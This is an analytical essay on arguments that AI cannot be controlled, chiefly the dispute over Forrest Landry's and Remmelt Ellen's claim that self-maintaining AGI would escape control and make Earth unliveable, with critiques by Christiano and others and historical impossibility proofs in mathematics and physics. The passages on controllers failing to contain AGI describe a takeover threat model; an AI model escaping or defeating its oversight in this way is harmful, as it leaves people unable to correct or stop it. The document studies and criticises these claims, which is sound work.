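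The comparison probably does more harm than good with readers who doubt an impossibility result, although Yampolskiy cites no experiment on its effect. A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's argument carefully, but it no longer matters if the argument is sound. The comparison also ties AI to one of the most polarised subjects in politics, against Baum's advice in the same paper. And it insults people who study AI because they think it could be catastrophic, such as the Cambridge researchers who answered the containment theorem. In 2026 Yampolskiy was still explaining disagreement partly by motive. He said on The Great Simplification that nobody had a real counterargument but that some people get paid very well to keep working on the problem. Yet he had just described colleagues who reply that of course no software is perfectly safe, and ask why he is talking about it. He seems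 to count this reply as agreement, but it is closer to an objection, because those colleagues accept the theorem and doubt that it matters.

Accusing a sceptic of denial also requires a consensus for the sceptic to deny. Yampolskiy defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but he answers the objection that most AI researchers are not worried by saying that facts are not subject to a vote. His 2022 paper says that, contrary to his own view, most researchers concerned with AI safety believe the control problem is solvable. An advocate who uses the climate comparison to defend an impossibility claim therefore invites the reply that the advocate is the one rejecting expert opinion.

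## The dispute over Forrest Landry's claim that safe AGI is impossible

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist from outside AI safety, argues that no AGI can stay safe for people in the long run. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has spent years trying to get AI safety researchers to consider the argument. Most of the people he approached already worried about AI, so they objected mainly to the claim of impossibility and the way he and Landry made it.

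Ellen began as a sceptic himself. When he first read a draft by Landry, in about 2021, he disliked the ambiguous prose and Landry's confidence. Some months later he questioned Landry for three hours on a call. Landry told him that probing the argument would prepare him to convince others, and Ellen replied that he first had to find out whether it made sense. Some of Landry's answers made sense to him, but others sounded like "a word salad". After months of further checking, he accepted the argument and started writing summaries of it for other researchers.

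### The argument from machines' physical needs

By AGI, Ellen means machinery that can do every job needed to keep itself in existence, from mining to making chips, without any people. He calls the core of the argument "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the physical material that the machinery consists of. It has three steps:

1. Machines need different conditions from people. Producing and running them involves extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals, and little oxygen or water.
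2. Selection favours those conditions. If a component happens to change its surroundings in a way that helps it to last or to get copied, there will be more components like it.
3. Control cannot correct every effect. A control system has to detect effects, model them, evaluate them and correct them, all with limited capacity, while selection acts on every physical effect, including those that nobody measures.

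Ellen concludes that the machinery would eventually make the Earth unliveable for people, whatever goals it started with. He has said the probability of this approaches 100%, in theory over infinite time and in practice over decades or centuries.

The argument doesn't require any machine to want this outcome. Ellen compares it to the evolution of feathers, which no dinosaur planned. Suppose one factory design leaks a chemical that happens to protect its pipes from rust. Those factories would last longer and become more common, even if nobody chose the design for its leak. Ellen therefore thinks giving an AI human-friendly goals would not be enough, because selection acts on a machine's side effects as well as on the plans its goals govern.

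He does not expect greater intelligence to help either, because a more intelligent system needs more components, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. For example, doubling the components from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000.

The step about control is the weakest. If nobody can correct every effect, it does not follow that the lethal effects are among those that slip through. Suppose that a harmful kind of component multiplies by 1 + s in each generation, and that controllers find and remove a fraction c of them. It spreads only if

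(1 + s)(1 − c) > 1

If harmful components have a 10% advantage (s = 0.1), removing just over 9% of them in each generation makes them rarer, however many harmless effects go unmonitored. Ellen could reply that controllers would not recognise the harmful components, because the damage comes from many small effects that add up. That may be true, but comparing the number of effects with the capacity to monitor them cannot show that the harm is hard to detect.

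### Automated correction and changed incentives

In October 2024 a critic asked Ellen why failures should build up until everyone is dead. The critic pointed out that semiconductor factories also go wrong in many small ways, but people and automated systems notice and correct the errors. Ellen replied that these factories are fairly safe for people partly because they depend on people. If too many workers died, the others would leave, and a modern chip factory also relies on suppliers across much of the world economy. Machinery that could maintain itself would not depend on people in this way, he argued, so deliberate control would be the only safeguard left. This is a real difference between the two cases and Ellen's best reply to any of his critics, but it doesn't settle whether deliberate control would be enough.

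The same critic brought up Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who has also argued that natural selection could make AIs dangerous. Hendrycks lists ways to counter this pressure, such as designing AI agents' motivations carefully, limiting their actions, and building institutions that reward cooperation. If people can create conditions in which harmless AIs do best, selection will favour harmless AIs. The critic did not see how anyone could be 99% sure that this would fail, especially since respected scientists have often got evolutionary arguments wrong. Ellen answered that selection acts on agents' physical components as well as on the competing agents themselves, and that it can turn an existing component to a new use. An incentive that works on an agent might therefore not affect its components. This is possible, and it gives a reason to doubt the countermeasures, but it does not prove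 that they would fail.

In an exchange under a 2023 post by Ellen, a commenter named Mitchell suggested that machines might use the rest of the solar system and leave the Earth alone. Ellen replied that some would stay behind, and that virtually all of them would have to hold back for people to survive. Mitchell then pointed out that parents can toilet-train a child, and that most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for a very long time, although the meat would be useful. He suggested that an AI might likewise have an instinct against pollution, and that a civilisation of AIs might have a culture that forbids exploiting the Earth.

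Ellen answered that infants depend on their parents, that cows and people need almost the same environment, and that 4,000 years of Hinduism is short on an evolutionary timescale. He then said he would not respond to another counterexample, because people who jumped from one to the next rarely examined the argument. His impatience is understandable, since a one-sentence counterexample takes a page to answer, but people will naturally offer counterexamples to a claim that something can never happen.

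Mitchell also said he could describe simple imaginary worlds in which control succeeds, and asked what makes it fail in the real world for every possible mind. Ellen replied that a system can control only a tiny part of its own effects. Another reader told Ellen that this seemed "more asserted than proven". Ellen explained the point again at greater length and added that anyone who disagreed would first have to show that the machinery could model the forces of selection acting on it. This demand shifts the burden of proof for his claim onto the people who doubt it.

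Mitchell liked much of what he read. He thought the attention to machines' physical needs made the danger more concrete, but calling the outcome logically inevitable weakened the case. He would have said instead that the problem may be unsolvable in practice and that building such machines is unwise. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also justify doing everything possible to restrict AI development. If so, Landry gains little from claiming logical inevitability, and the claim lost him some of Mitchell's agreement.

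### What Christiano read

Around the end of 2022, Ellen posted on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, describing how he had come to accept the argument. He asked readers to be patient and warned them not to expect a short, precise and intuitive summary, since he had already tried to write seven. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, replied that he had done a "light reading" of Landry and explained why he would not go deeper.

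Christiano followed the links for the claim that AI safety is impossible and arrived at an article by Landry. In it, Landry claims that people can already know with complete certainty that aligning AGI is "100% impossible" by any present or future method. Christiano thought this sounded crazy. He wrote that people very rarely say such a thing without a very clear argument, and that it would be an exaggeration even about perpetual motion machines, where the argument is very strong. He later added that he would forgive the exaggeration in that case.

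The article also likened "our proof" to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that explains why no general formula built from roots solves equations of degree five, and said the proof had aspects of Gödel's theorem too. Christiano knew both pieces of mathematics and wrote that he was "very much in the market for an argument of similar type" against alignment. But he found that Landry kept alluding to limits without saying what they were or how anyone could become confident of them. A key passage relied on an "IM triple", which the article did not define and Christiano could not find by searching. He called the references to the halting problem and Rice's theorem "at best an allegory", since the article had no mathematics to connect them to its conclusion.

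The word "proof" also bothered him. He accepted that researchers often call an argument a proof when they expect they could turn it into one, and that they may call a less certain argument a proof sketch. But he thought Landry's argument was something else entirely, and that calling it a proof was a red flag because cranks always do that. He said this was not his main reason for dismissing the article, and that he would have had more sympathy for an author who admitted to using the word differently from mathematicians.

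Christiano concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He allowed that this might reflect a blind spot in that community and suggested that the next step was to explain the argument more clearly.

These comments support a judgement about one article. They do not refute Landry's argument, and Christiano did not claim that they did. His one substantive objection was that the long-term effects of having a child are also hard to analyse, yet people find acceptable ways to have children. Ellen replied that a child needs the same air, water and temperatures as everyone else, while AGI would not. This is the first step of the argument about physical needs, but Christiano had not found any step in the article that would distinguish AGI from a child. Landry's summary of his case had therefore failed to convey one of its main premises to a mathematically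 trained reader who wanted to find a real argument.

### Ellen's and Landry's answers

Ellen accused Christiano of a double standard. Christiano had once written that it "feels" to him as if it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment, and Ellen complained that forum readers accept this at face value. Landry had worked on his claim for 15 years and written hundreds of pages, but they dismissed it. Another commenter, Slider, suspected an "isolated demand of rigour", meaning that Christiano was asking more of Landry than he would of others. The complaint has some merit, because a whole research programme can rest on the hope that alignment is possible, and few people ask what justifies that hope. But Christiano had reported a hunch, whereas Landry had claimed certainty. A fairer comparison would be with somebody who said they were 100% sure alignment could succeed.

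The charge of gatekeeping is stronger. Ellen thought that when a well-known researcher says "crankery", other people feel they needn't look for themselves. Almost two years later, in October 2024, the critic who asked about semiconductor factories quoted Christiano's sentence as evidence of what the community thought. So Christiano's opinion of one article, formed after what he called a light reading, was treated as a judgement of the whole argument.

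Ellen and Landry also compared the case with Gödel's. Ellen wrote that if Gödel had published only an outline of his method and a startling conclusion, a famous colleague could have dismissed him for the same reasons. Landry added that Gödel's readers had a large inferential distance to cover, and that nobody could have followed the proof by quickly reading a forum post once. That is a good reason to be patient with a difficult proof, but Gödel published one that specialists could check, and Christiano had asked for a link to Landry's if there was one.

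Landry's reply probably did more to confirm Christiano's impression than to change it. He argued that anyone who calls it an exaggeration to be 100% certain that perpetual motion machines are impossible is the real crank, because they reject the conservation of energy and with it the basis of logic. This does not follow, because a physicist can rely on the conservation of energy and still say that no law known from observation is completely certain.

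Landry also said he had included the phrase about 100% on purpose. He called it "spice", intended to expose readers who care more about their standing in a group than about rigorous reasoning. This is a poor test, because it also puts off careful readers who have learned that scientists seldom claim complete certainty. He also proposed that once a person has clearly rejected one known truth, everyone should ignore whatever else that person says. That rule is harsher than Christiano's, since a single sentence is enough to dismiss someone.

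In a message that Ellen passed on, Landry explained the phrase more helpfully. By "100% knowable" he meant that the analytic part of an argument is finite, with every statement present, every step correct and definitions that will never need revision. He said a good test is whether one can convert the argument into a computer program that compiles and works. If the article had included this explanation, readers would at least have known that the figure was not an ordinary estimate of confidence. But a program can only test the reasoning. One commenter pointed out that the claim that AGI will inevitably behave in certain ways is falsifiable, so people have to check it by investigating the world.

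### How the advocates explained their readers

The day after an exchange with Christiano, Ellen commented on it under another post, taken from Landry's list of biases in judging extinction risks. The post covered reactive devaluation, people's tendency to think less of a proposal because of who made it. Ellen said he was surprised how well Landry's text, which dates from 2015, matched the reactions. He also reported a grant evaluator's warning that few AI safety researchers would even try to read a formal impossibility theorem, because they would be too strongly motivated against its conclusion.

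A reader told Ellen that the post would only set off more crank alarms. The same discussion included an argument against Ellen's diagnosis. Christiano often said how useful hard evidence that an approach was doomed would be, since researchers could then move on to something else, so a correct proof that alignment is impossible would probably delight him. Ellen said he respected this view. People do not always welcome what they say they would, but Christiano had at least looked for the proof.

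Ellen gave two reasons for not simply handing over Landry's argument: researchers tend to jump ahead to whether the conclusion is believable, and Landry's analytic language would be unclear even to an accomplished mathematician who skimmed it. He wanted some sign that readers would follow the steps carefully before he and Landry presented them. The sceptics thought this was backwards, since they could not show that they would read a text carefully until they had it.

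Explanations of this kind are also hard to test when people apply them to every outcome. Ellen said that of the dozens of AI safety people who spoke with him and Landry one to one, most reacted sceptically at once and then found reasons to stop reading. He counts this as a failure to listen, and he is probably right in some cases, since he had reacted the same way himself. But Lucius, a former AI Safety Camp participant, discussed the argument with Ellen at length in a shared document, as did Quintin Pope, another researcher. Lucius found it unconvincing and eventually gave up because he felt he was not getting through. Ellen later told him that it is impossible to convince someone who is not open to being convinced, though Lucius might have said the same about Ellen.

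### Brevity against completeness

One reader asked for a short, concrete and fully specified argument that used a simple setup to show why nobody could control a superhuman AGI. Ellen replied that this was not possible, because an argument as simple as a toy model is not fully specified, and a fully specified one has so many unfamiliar steps that readers feel overwhelmed and give up. If the argument is in a formal language, he added, readers have to learn that language first. The reader later agreed that the request had not been sensible, but said that even an incomplete toy model would be a big step forward in communication.

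The reader may have conceded too much. A toy model can be short and completely specified, because nothing outside the model has to be specified. The program in the 2021 containment theorem has two lines, and anyone can check what follows from it. A short model can't describe the real world completely, so an author has to argue separately that the model resembles real AI. If Ellen had split the task this way, sceptics could have checked the mathematics in an afternoon and then argued about the resemblance, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

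He also kept rewriting the summaries and explained premises to people one at a time. By his account, these conversations worked only for a few people who were patient enough to ask questions and paraphrase the argument back to him. In 2023 he published the long post that Mitchell answered, and he still recommends it as the main explanation. He and Landry also replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning", because readers expected a proof to use mathematical notation. The change removed one reason for distrust, but "formal" still suggests steps that somebody else can check.

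### Eight hours with Anders Sandberg

Their most promising attempt was with Anders Sandberg, a researcher known at Oxford for his grasp of many academic fields. He and Landry had five conversations, beginning at a conference panel and ending with a simplified model. Remmelt Ellen says it took eight hours to convey the model clearly to Sandberg. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (9 November 2024), Ellen then advertised for people to help turn it into mathematics. They were to work at AI Safety Camp and draft at least one paper by the following April.

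The name comes from hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that changing one bit of the input changes about half of the output. Sandberg proposed to model the AGI and the system meant to control it as functions that turn strings of bits into other strings. The functions would differ in complexity and in "hashiness", or how much they mix information. If an output bit copies the third input bit, a controller can predict it by looking at that one bit. If every output bit depends on all the input bits in a scrambled way, there may be no quicker way to predict the output than running the whole function, in which case a controller much smaller than the AGI could not keep up.

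A theorem about such functions would be useful, but the scope gap would remain. Engineers mostly try to build systems that do not behave like hash functions, and nobody would buy a car that changed direction unpredictably when the driver turned the wheel slightly. Ellen could reply that small causes do have large, unpredictable effects in the world outside the machine, as they do in the weather. But in describing the model, he himself asks how mixed together the lethal and harmless outcomes are. If they lie in large separate regions, a controller can stay well inside the safe one without exact predictions.

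In the November 2024 post, Ellen acknowledged that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves AGI uncontainable from empirically sound premises. He asked applicants not to look for flaws before they understood the model, and admitted that he was asking them to trust, without good evidence in advance, that this was worth their time. He planned to leave the claim that AGI converges on human extinction for later work, so even if the project had fully succeeded, it would have established only that control is limited.

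*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, published in September 2025, lists a team of Thibaud Veron, Aybars Kocoglu, Remmelt Ellen, Landry and Sandberg. No theorem seems to have appeared by April 2026. Ellen's list of forum posts up to that month has no title announcing one, though a paper published elsewhere might not be listed. His four posts on evolution and control between July and October 2025 received between 2 and 17 points from readers' votes. In September 2025, his post about Anthropic's researchers received 129 points and his post about American conservatives who oppose AI received 152. The topics differ, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that forum readers had not simply lost interest in Ellen.

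### The Stop AI thread

In October 2024 the argument became part of a protest. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) explained why an activist group he helped to organise planned to peacefully block the entrance to OpenAI's office on 21 October. The post had a score of −13 on one of the forums where he published it. One commenter wished that the group would not tie itself to the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely, writing that even its natural supporters would have to say they broadly agreed but did not share the certainty.

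The critic who quoted Christiano went further and said that people who care about clear thinking should condemn crankery even when they agree with its conclusions. The critic's signs of crankery included a claim to have a full mathematical proof, the use of Gödel and Galois, and an essay formatted like a poem. Ellen denied claiming a mathematical proof and said that the mention of Gödel and Galois was a teaching device. He said that Landry uses short lines so that readers can take in each claim separately. The article that Christiano quoted supports Ellen on Gödel and Galois, since it only described the technique as "akin to" Galois theory. But it also used the phrase "our proof", which gave readers some reason to expect a proof.

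The critic had read more of Landry's work than Christiano had, including, by their own account, about 50 pages of his articles, and had looked through a 134-page version of his 517-page book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*. The critic found the articles reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident, and could make no sense of the book. The critic expected that a paper written with Sandberg would probably not be crankery, but that its premises would be too strong for it to matter much for AI. The exchange improved once the two were discussing factories and natural selection. Ellen and Landry each wrote a long answer, and Ellen later noted that the critic had not replied. People abandon forum threads for many reasons, but a critic who asks for arguments and then disappears gives an advocate some reason to doubt that the request was sincere.

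Ellen also appealed to other people's judgement. He asked why Sandberg would work with a crank, and mentioned that Jim Rutt, a former chair of the Santa Fe Institute who distrusts metaphysics, had read the book and interviewed Landry three times. Elsewhere he reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted $170,000 to Landry's work, which he said meant that some grant investigators "were willing to bet on this work". These facts, all reported by Ellen, are reasons to consider the argument, but they don't show that Sandberg, Rutt or the fund accepted its conclusion. In his description of the model, Sandberg himself calls uncontrollability a "thesis" to analyse.

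To a commenter who complained of black-and-white thinking, Ellen replied that logical reasoning is necessarily black and white. If nobody can find a fault in the premises or the steps, he argued, the rational response is to accept the conclusion, however extreme it sounds. He is right that a step is either valid or invalid, but confidence in premises about the world comes in degrees. If an argument needs five independent premises and a reader is 90% sure of each, the argument supports only about 59% confidence in its conclusion. To reach 99%, the reader would have to be about 99.8% sure of each premise.

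### The cost to AI Safety Camp

The dispute also affected the camp's reputation, though the evidence is all personal testimony and nobody offered figures on applications. In a discussion of the camp's funding around the time of the formalisation project, one commenter recalled at least three or four conversations in which people were substantially hesitant to take part because of Ellen. The commenter would advise people against joining for the same reason. Lucius said this report gave him "serious pause", but he had not heard such things himself and recent camps seemed obviously good to him. Another participant asked whether people feared for their own reputations or expected a bad experience, which would be very different complaints.

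Lucius had also used the word "crank", and Ellen said he was disappointed to be written off in one sentence. Lucius called the disappointment fair but did not take the word back. He wrote that he still liked and respected Ellen but thought Ellen was wrong about this technical matter in the way people imagine when they hear "crank". Ellen said he respected Lucius too, but objected that "I did not find it convincing" is a statement of conviction, and that a reader cannot learn from it where the argument fails.

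In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's co-organiser explained that the two of them had split the programme into two streams because they had different beliefs about AI risk, with each free to accept projects into their own. The camp survived, and in March 2026 it was raising money for a twelfth edition. The argument may have harmed the camp, but colleagues who disagreed with Ellen could still work with him.

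### Signs of crankery as a filter

Researchers cannot read everything, so they look for signs that a manuscript is not worth reading. In this dispute, some of those signs are much more informative than others.

| Sign | Why a reader might stop | What the reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of complete certainty | Careful authors rarely make one about the real world | The author may mean only that the logic is complete |
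| "Proof" for an argument without mathematics | There may be nothing to check | Philosophers and engineers also use formal methods outside ordinary mathematics |
| Famous theorems without a derivation | The names may be there to impress | The comparison may be a teaching aid |
| Private vocabulary | Learning it takes a long time and may lead nowhere | A new idea sometimes needs new terms |
| Unusual layout | Many weak manuscripts look odd | Layout has no bearing on whether an argument is sound |

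One commenter told Christiano that the word "proof" does little to identify cranks, because people of all kinds use it loosely and a sign of bad work is useful only if it is more common in bad work than in good work. The missing derivation is much better evidence, because a reader who looks for the argument and cannot find it has learned something about its substance.

Skipping manuscripts that show the signs saves a lot of time. A researcher who received 50 such manuscripts a year and spent on each the eight hours that Sandberg needed would spend ten working weeks on them. Suppose that one manuscript in 1,000 is sound, and that the signs appear in 90% of the unsound ones and 30% of the sound ones. A reader who skips every manuscript with the signs has to read only about 100 of the 1,000, and has a 30% chance of missing the sound one. These figures are invented, but most people would accept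 a trade-off like this.

Judging manuscripts by surface signs is riskier when all readers rely on the same ones. If ten readers judged a sound manuscript by ten unrelated methods, each with a 30% chance of missing that it was sound, the chance that all ten would miss it is less than one in 100,000. If they all look for the same signs, or repeat the opinion of one respected colleague, the chance stays at 30%. That is a large risk for a claim about human extinction, and a field can avoid it with little effort by having one or two competent people read such a manuscript properly and publish what they find. Sandberg came closest to doing this for Landry, but a model he helped to design is not an independent review of the argument behind it.

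In the Stop AI thread, Ellen suggested that a reader without the time to assess an argument can admit that, rely on rules of thumb that have worked before, and stay open to hearing from someone who does read it. Christiano had said most of this when he called his reading light and declined to go further, but he went beyond it when he predicted what the entire scientific community would think.

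## How impossibility proofs were received in mathematics, physics and computing

Both sides in the dispute over Landry's argument could appeal to history. Ellen and Landry thought of Gödel, whose readers needed patience, while their critics thought of cranks. Some people have refused to accept sound proofs of impossibility, and whole fields have accepted conclusions that nobody had proved. The five cases below ended in different ways.

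### Angle trisectors and refuters of Cantor

People kept trying to trisect angles with ruler and compass long after Wantzel's 1837 impossibility proof. Dudley (1994) collected their attempts in *The Trisectors*. In 2009 he warned geometry students in Oklahoma that trisection can become a dangerous obsession, and told them that it can't be done "because it's been proved you can't" (Mathematical Association of America [MAA], 2009).

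Some would-be trisectors are unsure what Wantzel proved. In an exchange in The Math Doctors' *Frequently Questioned Answers*, a seventh-grade mathematics teacher who thought they had found a method asked whether somebody had proved trisection impossible or whether nobody had yet proved it possible. A short explanation of the difference between an impossible problem and an unsolved one may be enough to clear up this confusion.

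Other trisectors have a method that seems to work. The web page *An angle trisection* reproduces a construction from Dudley's book. Take an angle α of less than 90° between two lines OA and OB, each of length 1, and draw a line through B parallel to OA. Extend OA to a point C at distance 2 from O and a point D at distance 3. Draw an arc around C from D up to the parallel line, and call the meeting point E. Mark the point F directly below E on OD. Finally, draw an arc around O from F up to the parallel line, and call the meeting point T. The angle β between OA and OT should then be a third of α. Since T is at height sin α and the distance OF is 2 + cos α,

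sin β = sin α / (2 + cos α)

For α = 90° this gives exactly 30°. For α = 60° it gives about 20.27° instead of 20°, and for angles up to 90° the error never exceeds about a third of a degree. Someone who checks the drawing with a protractor will probably conclude that the method works. But Wantzel's theorem allows good approximations, so this one is no evidence against it.

People have also tried to refute Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that no list, even an infinite one, contains all the real numbers. Given a list of decimals between 0 and 1, one for each positive integer, we can build a new decimal b. The nth digit of b is 4 if the nth digit of the nth number is 5, and 5 otherwise. Then b differs from each number on the list in at least one digit, so the list is incomplete.

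In *An Editor Recalls Some Hopeless Papers*, Hodges (1998) described attempted refutations of Cantor's argument that about two dozen people had sent him over some twenty years, when he was an editor or referee for logic journals. He found nothing wrong with the argument, but he was interested in their mistakes.

Several of them never attacked the argument. They said that Cantor should have listed the integers in a different order, with some integers coming after infinitely many others, so that the late ones could be matched with the missing decimals. Others wanted to allow integers with infinitely many digits. Hodges answered that a different argument's failure to reach Cantor's conclusion has no bearing on Cantor's argument. He thought such authors disliked the conclusion and so outlawed one of the steps leading to it. He added that professional logicians sometimes treat paradoxes in the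 same way.

Two authors made mistakes about "every" and "some". One agreed that every list leaves out some number, but denied that this makes a complete list impossible. The other thought Cantor had proved that a single number is missing from every list, which cannot be true, since anyone can put that number at the top of a new list. People could easily make the second mistake about AI, by going from "every checker fails on some program" to "there is a single program on which every checker fails".

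Hodges called one author's attempted refutation of Cantor's argument "a flash of unintended brilliance". The author assumed that the argument is valid and then used it. Many versions of the argument assume a complete list and end in a contradiction, so the author concluded that the argument is not valid. But the contradiction comes from assuming that the list is complete, not from assuming that the argument is valid. If the refutation succeeded, it would also refute every other proof by contradiction.

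Bad teaching contributed to some of the errors. One author objected that nobody can write out an infinite table, but the logician Stephen Kleene does tell readers to write one down in a respected textbook. Another complained that Cantor assumes there is a list. Cantor does so only for the sake of argument, and Hodges found that logicians themselves struggle to explain what this kind of assuming is. He quotes a passage by the logician Evert Beth that he considers as bad as anything in the refutations, and says readers overlook its faults partly because they believe Beth's conclusions.

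Hodges warned against thinking that the authors were mad. He spoke to a few of them, and although one or two were clearly confused, the others were "as sane as you or me". Several said they had trained as philosophers, and philosophy students learn to take nothing on trust. He guessed that Cantor's argument is often the first people meet in mathematics whose conclusion has no connection with anything they have experienced or can picture.

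Neither dispute really ended. Mathematicians did not doubt the proofs, and Hodges returned the papers with comments he hoped were helpful. At least one refuter, an engineer named William Dilworth, published his refutation in the journal of a state academy of sciences. In 1995 he sued Dudley for libel for calling him a crank, and the court dismissed the case.

### Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables

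Dudley also told the students in Oklahoma that a proven result can never change. This is true if the proof is correct and people understand what it proves. But for about thirty years, most physicists were wrong about whether a famous argument by John von Neumann was correct, what it proved, or both.

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Some physicists hoped that particles have unknown properties, called hidden variables, that fix every result in advance. In a 1932 book on the mathematics of the theory, von Neumann argued that hidden variables are incompatible with quantum mechanics.

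His argument depends on an assumption about averages, which an electron's spin can illustrate. In suitable units, measuring the spin in any direction gives +1 or −1. Let A be the spin in one direction and B the spin at right angles to it. To measure A + B, a physicist turns the apparatus halfway between the two directions, and the result is always +√2 or −√2. Over many measurements, the average of A + B equals the average of A plus the average of B.

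Von Neumann required averages to add in this way for hidden-variable states too. In such a state every quantity has one definite value, so its average is that value. The value of A + B would then have to equal the value of A plus the value of B. But that sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, never √2 or −√2, so no such state exists.

Grete Hermann, a mathematician and philosopher, objected in 1935 to von Neumann's assumption that averages add. They do add in ordinary quantum states, but he also needed them to add in the hypothetical states he wanted to exclude. She wrote that this was "justified neither by previous experience nor by the hitherto confirmed theory of quantum mechanics", as *Hidden Variables* (2024) quotes her. John Bell, a physicist who did not know of her work, published the same objection in 1966 and constructed a simple counterexample.

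A model much like Bell's needs only one hidden number λ, equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Suppose a physicist has prepared the electron so that measuring A always gives +1. Let the spin in a direction at an angle θ to that of A be +1 if λ is below cos θ, and −1 otherwise. This rule gives the same probabilities as quantum mechanics for every measurement of a single electron's spin. The averages of A, B and A + B are 1, 0 and 1, so the averages add. But if λ = 0.5, the individual values are +1, −1 and +√2, which don't add. This is consistent, because each measurement needs a different setting of the apparatus, so nobody can make all three at once.

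According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), scientists ignored Hermann's criticism for nearly 30 years and went on citing von Neumann's proof. *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) attributes their acceptance of the proof to von Neumann's reputation. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics, which people thought von Neumann had proved impossible. Physicists then began to examine the proof more closely, and Bell's papers were the most influential of those that followed.

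Hermann named the exact assumption that failed in von Neumann's proof, so anyone with the training could check her objection. She was defending the philosophical view that any scientific account of the world needs causes, and a reader who judged her by that motive would have dismissed her. Someone looking for signs of crankery might also have stopped reading on learning that a philosopher claimed to have found a mistake by von Neumann.

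Dennis Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), argues that critics misread von Neumann, who claimed to exclude only hidden variables that fit into the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics, where additivity is reasonable. *Homer nodded* (2018) rejects this defence, which Jeffrey Bub had begun in 2010, and agrees with Hermann and Bell that the argument has a gap. On either account, physicists were not justified in concluding from von Neumann's argument that hidden variables were impossible. The two sides disagree about whether only his readers overlooked the argument's limited scope or von Neumann overlooked it himself.

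Bell objected to a bad impossibility proof, but he then proved an impossibility theorem of his own, which excludes hidden variables if distant measurements cannot influence each other.

### Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on a simple type of neural network. Nobody has found an error that overturns the proofs, but many readers took the limits to apply to neural networks in general.

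They studied a version of the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. The machine has a grid of input points, like a retina, and a layer of units that each receive input from some of the points. An output unit multiplies each signal from this layer by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights.

A small case shows why such a machine is limited. Suppose an output unit receives two inputs directly, each 0 or 1, and should fire only if exactly one of them is 1 (the "exclusive-or" function). Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must fire when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, and no choice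 of weights and threshold can compute the function.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active points on a grid is odd or even only if at least one unit in its middle layer receives input from every point. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 input points, but each middle unit could receive at most 40 connections, so no training could have enabled it to do this for the whole grid. Minsky and Papert also proved that, to tell whether a figure is in one piece, a perceptron needs a unit whose number of inputs grows without limit as the grid gets larger. They acknowledged that they had chosen a restricted machine, writing that "if we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory".

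A network with another layer can easily compute functions that the simple one cannot, such as exclusive-or. In one such network, both inputs have a weight of 1 and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. A hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1 and sends the output unit a signal of −2. The total is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below the threshold, so the output unit does not fire. Researchers knew in the 1960s that hidden units could do this, but they did not know a good way to train them.

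Minsky and Papert had no theorem about that problem. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called explaining or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Yet many people in AI took their book to show that the whole approach was not worth pursuing, as *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) documents from interviews and publications.

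Some neural network researchers objected at the time. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, wrote in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. He pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception need not be able to either. Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford, later told Olazaran that the results had seemed irrelevant to him because his group was working on much more complicated networks.

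These objections about scope were correct, but they had little effect. By 1969 Widrow had moved on to signal processing, and another leading group had switched to robotics after its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt could not get the money he wanted for large machines, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. The main American military funding agency supported the rival approach to AI, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols by rules. Since the decline had begun before the book came out, the theorems cannot have been its only cause, although Minsky and Papert's arguments had been circulating for some years by then.

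Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that the standard interpretation of the proofs resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. In his thesis he goes further, saying that before the controversy closed, neither side's case was more rational than the other's. This is persuasive about the judgement on larger networks, where neither side had a proof, but less so about the theorems, which the defenders of neural networks did not dispute.

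The controversy reopened in the 1980s, when researchers popularised back-propagation, a method for training neural networks with hidden layers, the kind used in today's large language models. By 1988 Papert was complaining that other researchers had used *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although he said that more than half of it reported surprising things that perceptrons could do. But in 1981 Minsky had said that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that "our book put a stop to those", so it is hard to blame readers alone for interpreting it as they did.

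People who doubted larger networks in 1970 had a reasonable case, since nobody could train such networks well. They should have presented this as an unsolved problem, which would have given others a reason to look for a training method. Citing a theorem about a smaller machine instead made it seem that no such method existed.

### What a proof about a program establishes

Computer scientists have also disagreed about positive proofs, such as those used in formal verification to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification was bound to fail as a way of giving people confidence in software. Koenig (2014) recalled in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages* that the paper "ignited a firestorm".

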